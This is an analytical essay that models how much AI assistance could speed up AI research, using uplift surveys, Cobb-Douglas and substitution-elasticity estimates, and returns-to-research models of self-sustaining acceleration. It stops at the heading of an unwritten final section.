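When AI can do 90% of the work, researchers have one-tenth of the final uplift with fixed proportions, and almost two-thirds with easier substitution.

People who expect early gains think that cheap copies of middling researchers can speed up research a lot. Anthropic argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI would speed up research considerably even if it never learned to choose good problems, because each person could direct far more work. If setting the direction is 5% of the job and AI does the rest almost instantly, Amdahl's law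 still allows a speedup of about 20 times. METR (2026) criticised a February 2026 Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it can automate all of it.

Technical workers' estimates are consistent with a gradual rise. In a survey by METR (2026), they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged such gains before. In the 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

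The opposing view is that research judgement (choosing problems, noticing dead ends, knowing which results to trust) limits everything else. Adding a thousand mediocre researchers with poor judgement would then mostly add mediocre projects. Chan and colleagues share Tadepalli's doubt that large numbers of mediocre researchers could replace an outstanding one. They conclude that each capability gain at the top of the range would add more research labour than a count of workers implies. But the same assumption also implies that AI systems at the bottom and middle of the range are less productive.

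### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI gets better at programming and then gradually takes on research. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages. AI first speeds up researchers who still oversee everything, then handles parts of projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone.

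Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought validation was the hard part, because AI can easily generate many ideas but must also tell which are good. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, that even experts with decades of experience struggle to identify the important ones, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional. One company researcher thought that once AI could evaluate its own answers, human time would no longer limit progress. Participants also named other limits, including computing power in 11 interviews and data in five.

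Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched the newest systems improve firsthand, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join such companies, and the companies have a financial reason to encourage that belief. Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. The interviews also predate the coding agents of 2026, so participants' remarks about AI's abilities at the time are out of date.

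### Evidence on research judgement

Later experiments test judgement more directly. In one that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

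Agents did much worse without a score to aim at. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but quickly abandoned them because of poor data, and they continued with unpromising ones even after their own automated reviews had found the problems. They also left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, so it isn't clear that running more copies would have helped.

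Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written the work. Newer models may do better, but none of the six that Epoch AI tested on its own staff's work in November 2026 met its standard for an employee.

Anthropic has also tested smaller decisions. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed various models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model or the researcher proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, models won only about 20% of the time. A company cannot tell in advance whether its researcher is about to choose well, so it still needs someone with good judgement to decide when to take the AI's advice.

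Weak judgement has not prevented early gains, since the uplift is still about 1.6 after Rush's corrections. But weak judgement may still prevent most of the much larger gains needed to reach an uplift of 350.

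## From more research labour to faster overall progress

A labour uplift of 350 does not make AI progress 350 times as fast, because experiments and larger training runs also need computing power.

### The two steps from labour to growth

Economists often describe output that depends on several inputs with a *Cobb-Douglas function*. For AI research it takes the form

speed of software progress = (labour uplift)<sup>a</sup> × (experiment compute)<sup>1 − a</sup>.

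*Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test research ideas, not to train the final model or run AI workers. In the formula, both inputs and the resulting speed are relative to what a company would have without AI help. The exponent a is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If a is 0.5, then 1% more labour makes software progress about 0.5% faster, however much labour the company already has.

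When labour and experiment compute are equally important, a is 0.5. If AI adds labour but no chips, software progress then rises with the square root of the uplift, so a 9-fold uplift triples it. The next step depends on s, the share of growth that comes from software:

growth multiplier = s × (speed of software progress) + (1 − s).

In the running example, s is 0.5, so a 9-fold uplift doubles total growth. A 100-fold uplift makes software progress 10 times as fast and total growth 5.5 times as fast. These increases in total growth match the two steady rises compared earlier, which gave crossing times of 2.1 and 1.1 years.

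Ryan Greenblatt's preferred constants in the Redwood Research post give labour slightly more weight, with a = 0.55 and software accounting for two-thirds of progress.

| Labour uplift | Software progress, a = 0.5 | Total growth, software half | Software progress, a = 0.55 | Total growth, software two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
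| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 13 | 8.7 |
| 350 | 19 | 9.9 | 25 | 17 |

Greenblatt trusts the function only while inputs grow less than about thirtyfold, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The first row is close to the estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, where a 1.6-fold speedup in engineering makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall speedup is smaller partly because engineering is only one part of research labour.

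The uplift needed to double total growth depends heavily on the exponent a. Greenblatt also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With software at two-thirds of progress, the required uplift is 3.7 if a is 0.7, 5.3 if it is 0.55, and 21 if it is 0.3. According to Greenblatt, the required uplift is about 8 in the AI Futures Project's timelines model. Kwa gives a lower figure of 3.5, but this is for doubling software progress alone.

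Anthropic has said that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was the fourfold gain in its staff survey, the required uplift would be about 40-fold. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this claim. The formula does give a required uplift of 39-fold, but only if a is 0.3 and software accounts for just half of growth.

Companies' budgets offer a rough check on the exponent a. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a is one-third, a 9-fold uplift only doubles software progress, and total growth rises by half. But that estimate covers more than research, and companies growing this fast may be far from the cheapest mix of people and chips.

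### Working backwards from faster progress

Forecasters who can measure overall progress can also run the calculation in reverse. Cotra starts from METR's finding, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

If faster software progress accounts for all of the doubling, the formula gives a software speedup of about 2.5 times if software is two-thirds of growth and 3 times if it is half. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, the labour uplift is the square of the software speedup, or about 4 to 9.

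That would be enough to double progress at the start. But faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Its human workforce is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra therefore suggests the uplift after several months of faster progress may be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12.

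The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have misjudged their own speedups badly before and the calculation is sensitive to the exponent. Before any allowance for used-up ideas, the range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3 to 5 if a is 0.7, and 10 to 39 if a is 0.3. Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April 2026 was only about 1.55. Uplift may have risen very quickly over the following months, but something other than labour may also have contributed.

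Growth in experiment compute could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that AI's share is below 50%, assuming that Anthropic scaled up compute in proportion to the uplift in its researchers' speed.

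Under the Cobb-Douglas function, software progress triples if labour and experiment compute both triple relative to their usual paths. Without the extra compute, the same effect would require a labour uplift of 9. Cotra's figure is therefore a good estimate of the uplift only if experiment compute stayed close to its earlier trend.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas function also makes a specific assumption about how well labour can make up for scarce compute. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, discard weak ideas before testing them and stop failing runs sooner. To that extent, labour and compute are *substitutes*. They are *complements* if each is of little use without more of the other. For example, if every promising idea needs a long run on thousands of chips, faster researchers will mostly add to the number of experiments waiting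 to run.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers in interviews how much faster progress would be if cognitive labour were abundant. Most said the main constraint was the time it takes to run experiments. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not speed up progress enormously.

Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between labour and experiment compute, not between coding and other research work. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals 1. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, software progress hits a ceiling no matter how much labour AI supplies.

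Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from companies' past choices. Wages at AI companies have risen relative to the price of computing power. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee. If it cannot, the ratio should have changed little. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by fitting the formula

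ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute).

One estimate used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It put σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make the two strong substitutes.

Their other version counts experiments instead of raw compute. As AI models grow, an experiment near the scale of the newest model needs more compute, so a company can double its research compute and still run no more experiments of that kind. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided research compute by the compute used to train the company's models, which adds a training-compute term to the formula. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their economic model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable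 from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a rising share of their budgets on compute. Given the falling price of compute, this suggests they were replacing labour with it, but given the rising price of experiments, it suggests they had to keep buying experiments because labour could not replace them.

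Each value of σ gives a different crossing time. The table assumes that labour and experiment compute start out equally important, that AI adds no chips, and that software accounts for half of growth. In the last column, growth rises steadily until it reaches the level for a 100-fold uplift at the top of the 3 OOMs.

| σ | Software progress, 9-fold uplift | Software progress, 100-fold uplift | Total growth, 100-fold uplift | Years to cross 3 OOMs |
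|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.89 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 10 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 2.58 | 4.2 | 35 | 18 | 0.5 |

Feedback shortens the crossing by 2.5 years if the raw-compute estimate is right, and not at all if labour and experiments are perfect complements. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, feedback still shortens the crossing by more than half a year.

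The value of 0.89 comes from a robustness check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would make compute and labour complements. It is close enough to 1 that the data can't rule out Cobb-Douglas. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowered the raw-compute estimate to 1.49. The experiment-based estimates stayed at or below zero in all of these checks. They were only slightly above zero when Whitfill and Wu used local wages to correct for the possibility that some other change had driven up both wages and compute use.

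Neither version rests on solid data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in the ratio would bias the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu warn that such changes could make the experiment-based estimate badly wrong, because their fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes.

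There is also some reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. But if raw compute and labour were strong complements, the enormous growth in compute would have left companies short of labour by now, and AI workers would speed up research a great deal. The pessimistic case therefore depends on experiments having to grow with the models.

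Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A company could randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would be expensive, but less so with AI workers in place of people. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

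### Gains that appear only at large scale

If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, the limit on how many large ones they can run matters much less. The history of software progress gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed newer components from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. These components together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Innovations they assessed from published work contributed a further factor of less than ten, so at small scale they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

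Most of the remaining gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from two changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. One was the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, which they extrapolate was worth a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. The other was a better division of compute between larger models and more training data. Measured in OOMs, these two changes make up 88% of the gain they reconstruct for 2023. That figure relies on a long extrapolation, because the models in their experiments had at most 29 million parameters, while leading models have many billions.

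Gains from larger training runs need no new research, which weakens the link between research labour and growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues estimate yearly progress at 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models, or about 0.2 and 0.4 OOM. On those figures, roughly half of the measured progress at the largest scale comes from growth in training compute.

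Suppose the same is true of the 0.5 OOM a year from software in the running example. A 9-fold uplift then triples only 0.25 OOM of it, so total growth rises to 1.5 OOMs a year instead of 2. With a 100-fold uplift, it rises to 3.25 instead of 5.5. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, how much AI speeds up software progress depends heavily on how much it can help produce and select training data.

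Improvements that help mainly at large scale may also be hard to discover. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its advantage was not obvious until models grew. Josephson's team also tested several improvements on a model about a ninth the size of GPT-2. Three that work at any scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, compared with 10- to 50-fold or more for the transformer at large scale. AI researchers with few chips could find more improvements like those three, but they might miss one like the transformer, which helps most at large scale.

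Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs at the largest scale have become rarer. Josephson thinks this is a fair point but answers that "small" experiments at leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more computing power than researchers had a few years ago. If the smallest useful experiment keeps growing with the models, extrapolation may not relieve the bottleneck for long.

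Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They detected the transformer's growing advantage with very small models, by comparing how quickly each design improved as they added compute. But they already knew which designs to compare. In 2020, researchers had extrapolated badly from experiments that were too small, among other errors, and concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models rather than more data. Companies corrected the resulting poor division of compute in 2022, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

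Better extrapolation from small experiments could be one of the most valuable things AI adds to research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full scale as from a full-scale one can run a thousand experiments with the same compute. The size of that fraction doesn't affect their conclusions if it stays fixed. But if AI triples research labour and also lets researchers learn the same amount from experiments a third the size, software progress triples with no additional chips, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

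### How many researchers can work at once

More chips would not remove every limit on adding researchers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that research can absorb only so much effort at once. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds.

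Standard models allow for some waste when many people work at once. In the earlier calculation that gave an uplift of 350, ten times as many researchers made progress only 3.5 times as fast. But each further tenfold increase multiplies speed by the same factor, so in these models a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell instead puts a ceiling on the speedup from adding researchers. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

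Two things limit how fast AI research can go. Many computations in a training run must wait for the results of earlier ones, and buying more chips lets a company run more experiments at once but doesn't make each one finish sooner. By Amdahl's law, a line of research that alternates between a week of thinking and a week of computation moves only about twice as fast when AI does the thinking 60 times as fast.

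The other limit is coordination. Copies of the same system duplicate work, wait for results and tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. But AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share code and records without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, though only once.

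What happens after full automation depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, it never becomes the main constraint, and the standard models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but the explosion takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

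Growth can be faster than with human researchers alone in all three cases, so the crossing can be shorter even in the last. A ceiling also slows growth most near the top of the range, where AI spends the least time. Suppose growth would rise steadily from 1 to 5.5 OOMs a year, but a ceiling stops it at 2.5, which corresponds to an uplift of 16. The crossing then takes 1.4 years instead of 1.1, even though the ceiling more than halves the final growth rate.

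A much lower ceiling would matter more, and nobody knows where the ceiling is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small public language-model program, train more efficiently. Researchers would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and find the size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. They could then test how much better coordination tools raise that size, to estimate how quickly the ceiling can rise. The experiment has to separate the effect of duplicated work from that of improvements becoming harder to find, since both make additional agents look less productive.

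## Returns to research and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better AI software gives a company more AI researchers, or more capable ones, to work on the next improvement. It also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. Whether progress can keep speeding up without more people or chips depends on which effect is stronger. Most studies of the question compare the two using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

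### The research production function

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues write the model as

dA/dt = A<sup>1 − β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>.

Here A is software efficiency and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or AI, adjusted for how good they are. The equation omits a constant that only sets the units.

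The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

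growth rate of A = E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>.

If β is 0, the same researchers can keep software efficiency growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, their growth rate falls to a tenth of the original by the time software is ten times as efficient.

Companies have kept software progress going by hiring more researchers. Growth stays constant if E<sup>λ</sup> rises exactly as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, which happens when A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of E. This ratio is the returns to research:

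r = λ/β.

When research labour grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort doubles as often as labour does, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 1.4, a company that gradually expands its research labour tenfold makes its software about 25 times as efficient.

### Three outcomes after full automation

Once AI does all the research, labour no longer depends on hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

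growth rate of A = c × A<sup>λ − β</sup>,

where c is another constant. There are three possible outcomes:

- If r is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves, and acceleration sustains itself.
- If r is exactly 1, the extra labour just makes up for the harder ideas, and growth stays exponential.
- If r is below 1, software keeps improving but ever more slowly.

Human research has never had a feedback loop this fast. Chan and colleagues estimate that at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

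The assumption that effective labour, E, rises in proportion to A is less certain than the algebra. It holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a company can run a given AI system. If A instead measures how efficiently it can train one, better software makes AI researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. If E rises as A<sup>q</sup> instead, acceleration sustains itself only if r × q is above 1.

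### How much of the research AI has to do

A company does not need full automation to pass the threshold. Suppose that its human staff supply a fixed amount of labour, H, and AI adds kA, so that E = H + kA. If AI supplies a share φ of the total, a 1% rise in A increases E by only φ%. The growth rate therefore changes by about λφ − β per cent, and it rises only if

φ > β/λ = 1/r.

The table gives this threshold for several values of r. The last column shows how many times larger the effective workforce must be than the human staff alone.

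| r | Share of research labour from AI | Effective workforce relative to human staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 6.0 times |
| 1.39 | 72% | 3.6 times |
| 1.9 | 53% | 2.1 times |

If r is 1 or less, no share is large enough.

The share φ is the percentage by which total research labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%, which is different from the share of tasks or code that AI handles. For example, if researchers had no use for more code, φ for additional coding labour would be close to zero, no matter how much of the code AI already wrote. When human and AI work are complements, running more copies of the same system can lower φ, because human work becomes the bottleneck. The company can then reach the threshold only by having AI take over more kinds of work.

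### Estimates of r

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while the number of papers doubled every two years, r would be 2.

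They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not yearly figures. So they started from a broad range of plausible values for λ and β, in which exponential growth was the typical outcome, and gave more weight to values that fitted the data. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

All three central estimates are above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values at which progress would fade.

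Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort directly, with figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency tripled each year, spending on compute rose 3.7-fold and staff numbers 2.3-fold. Compute accounted for about two-thirds of research spending. In natural logarithms,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

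Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 in much the same way, from estimates that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. With this method, r is close to the threshold, so a small error in any growth rate would change whether acceleration sustains itself.

These calculations count both chips and people as inputs. If automation adds labour but no experiment compute, and the two combine as in a Cobb-Douglas function, r must be multiplied by labour's weight of about one-third. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their central estimates below 1.

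### What could make the estimates wrong

A paper count depends on where one draws the boundaries of a field. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, but a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision work to which that idea owes a lot. Figures for a single company leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research. Including it would lower the measured growth of effort and so raise r. But academic ideas may be less useful at the scale of the largest training runs, in which case leaving them out distorts the estimate only slightly.

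Growth in training compute probably biases estimates of r upwards. Chan and colleagues note that some of the gains credited to researchers may have depended on larger training runs, as much of the transformer's gain did.

Other omissions bias estimates of r downwards. Most estimates cover only the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and miss improvements made afterwards. They may also undervalue gains in capability. If doubling training efficiency helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers twice, an r of 1.4 becomes 2.8. Guesses at this multiplier, which is 2 in the example, range from about 1.7 to 2.5, but the evidence for them is thin.

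The individual exponents are even less certain than r. The estimates of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is still reasonably accurate. They warn that economists built the model for economies in which researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an automated company's research labour could grow by several orders of magnitude over the same period. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software eventually reaches physical limits.

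### Crossing times with self-sustaining acceleration

Chan and colleagues average the exponents over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. This makes r about 1.39 and the growth rate proportional to A<sup>0.39</sup>. Each doubling of efficiency makes growth 2<sup>0.39</sup> = 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on the recent rate of progress in training efficiency from software alone. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Growth is ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine:

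4.5 × (1 − 0.76<sup>9</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

To turn this into a crossing time, note that doubling every 4.5 months is about 0.80 OOM a year. If chips stay fixed and all growth comes from software, the growth rate after x OOMs is 0.80 × 10<sup>0.39x</sup>. Integrating over the width W gives

T = (1 − 10<sup>−0.39W</sup>) ÷ (0.39 × 0.80 × ln 10).

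The table compares this with a constant 0.80 OOM a year. The last column halves both exponents, to λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505, which keeps r the same but avoids the unrealistic λ of 1.40.

| Width, OOMs | Constant rate, years | λ = 1.40, years | λ = 0.70, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

(These times are slightly shorter than the method of Chan and colleagues would give. The formula treats 4.5 months as the doubling time at the very start, whereas they treat it as the full length of the first doubling, during which growth already picks up.)

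With the original exponents, widening the range from 2 to 4 OOMs adds about 0.2 years to the crossing, compared with 2.5 years at a constant rate. However wide the range, the crossing never takes more than 1.4 years, because the formula reaches infinity at that point, though a physical process may not be able to follow it that far. Uncertainty about the width of the range dominates a constant-rate forecast but hardly matters if feedback is this strong from the start.

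The last column shows that r alone does not determine the crossing time. The growth rate depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, so halving both exponents halves the rate at which growth accelerates. A 3-OOM crossing then takes 2.1 years instead of 1.3. Better estimates of r would not remove this uncertainty, because the data do not determine the exponents separately.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes full automation from the bottom of the range, where AI is only a weak researcher. Suppose instead that AI supplies a third of research labour at the bottom, the human staff never grows, and the exponents are 1.40 and 1.01. Growth slows at first because AI's share is well below the 72% threshold. By the time AI's share reaches the threshold, after 0.7 OOM, growth has fallen to 64% of its starting rate. It then picks up and returns to its starting rate at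 1.6 OOMs.

By the end of 3 OOMs, growth is more than three times as fast as at the start. But the crossing still takes 3.8 years, about the same as at a constant rate, because slower growth early on offsets the time saved by faster growth later. A company can therefore enter self-sustaining acceleration inside the human range without crossing it any faster than a constant-rate forecast implies.

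### Crossing the range while progress fades

AI can cross the human range quickly even if r is below 1, because r mainly determines the long-run path, as Ho and Whitfill note. Over a limited range, the size of the initial speed-up can matter more.

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1, so r is 0.8, and that AI takes over research at the bottom of the range and immediately makes software progress five times as fast. In a Cobb-Douglas function that weights labour and experiments equally, this needs a labour uplift of 25. Growth starts at 4 OOMs a year and then falls, dropping below the earlier constant rate of 0.80 OOMs a year after 3.5 OOMs. The first 3 OOMs take 1.6 years, compared with 3.7 at the constant rate. The first 2 take 0.8 years, less than the 1.2 years on the self-sustaining path with no initial jump.

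The jump helps less the faster progress slows afterward. If a fixed supply of experiment compute cuts λ to a third of 1.40, r is 0.46. After the same fivefold jump, growth then falls back to 0.80 OOM a year once progress reaches 1.3 OOMs. Crossing 2 OOMs takes 2.2 years, slightly less than at the constant rate, but crossing 3 OOMs takes 8.3 years.

That last figure is long because people and chips never increase, whereas the constant rate it is compared with came from years in which both grew quickly. If they continue to grow, a weak loop can make progress faster for as long as they do. Let human labour grow at a rate n, and let growth in chips increase the number of AI researchers at the same rate, before counting any software gains. If AI labour has a weight of φ, total research labour grows at n plus φ times the growth rate of A. Steady progress requires A to grow r times as fast as labour,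 so

growth rate of A = r × n ÷ (1 − φr).

Without AI, the rate of software progress would be r × n. If r is 0.8 and AI supplies half the labour (φ = 0.5), software progress is eventually 1.7 times as fast as without AI. The rate rises without limit as φ approaches 1/r, which is again the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Below that threshold, feedback multiplies the effect of growth in people and chips but cannot replace that growth.

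### A test based on capability scores

Nobody can count effective AI researchers directly. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing how a software gain raises a model's capabilities, and how much those capabilities then add to research. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from software > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Comparing models suggests that ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 15 points for each tenfold increase. They assume that a software gain has the same effect as an equal gain in compute, and set the returns to research at 1. Acceleration is then self-sustaining only if each ECI point raises research productivity by at least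 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain, though with a different model, Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 4<sup>1/16</sup> = 1.09, or 9% per point. At that rate, research productivity would rise 3.7-fold over an OOM, but the condition requires a tenfold rise.

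The 9% is probably too high. Staff probably overestimated their gain, and if labour has half the weight in research, even a real fourfold gain would only double research productivity, an increase of about 4% a point.

But the 15% threshold may also be too high, because it falls as the returns to research, r, rise. It is 11% if r is 1.39 and 8% if r is 1.9. At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to meet the threshold.

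Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase in the gain per point, and self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. If research productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points, but one of the two doublings came in the last four, each of those four points added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

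In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors say that the calibration is a first draft and very loose, and that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful as a guide to what to measure than as evidence that the threshold is still some way off.

### Whether the loop lasts beyond one order of magnitude

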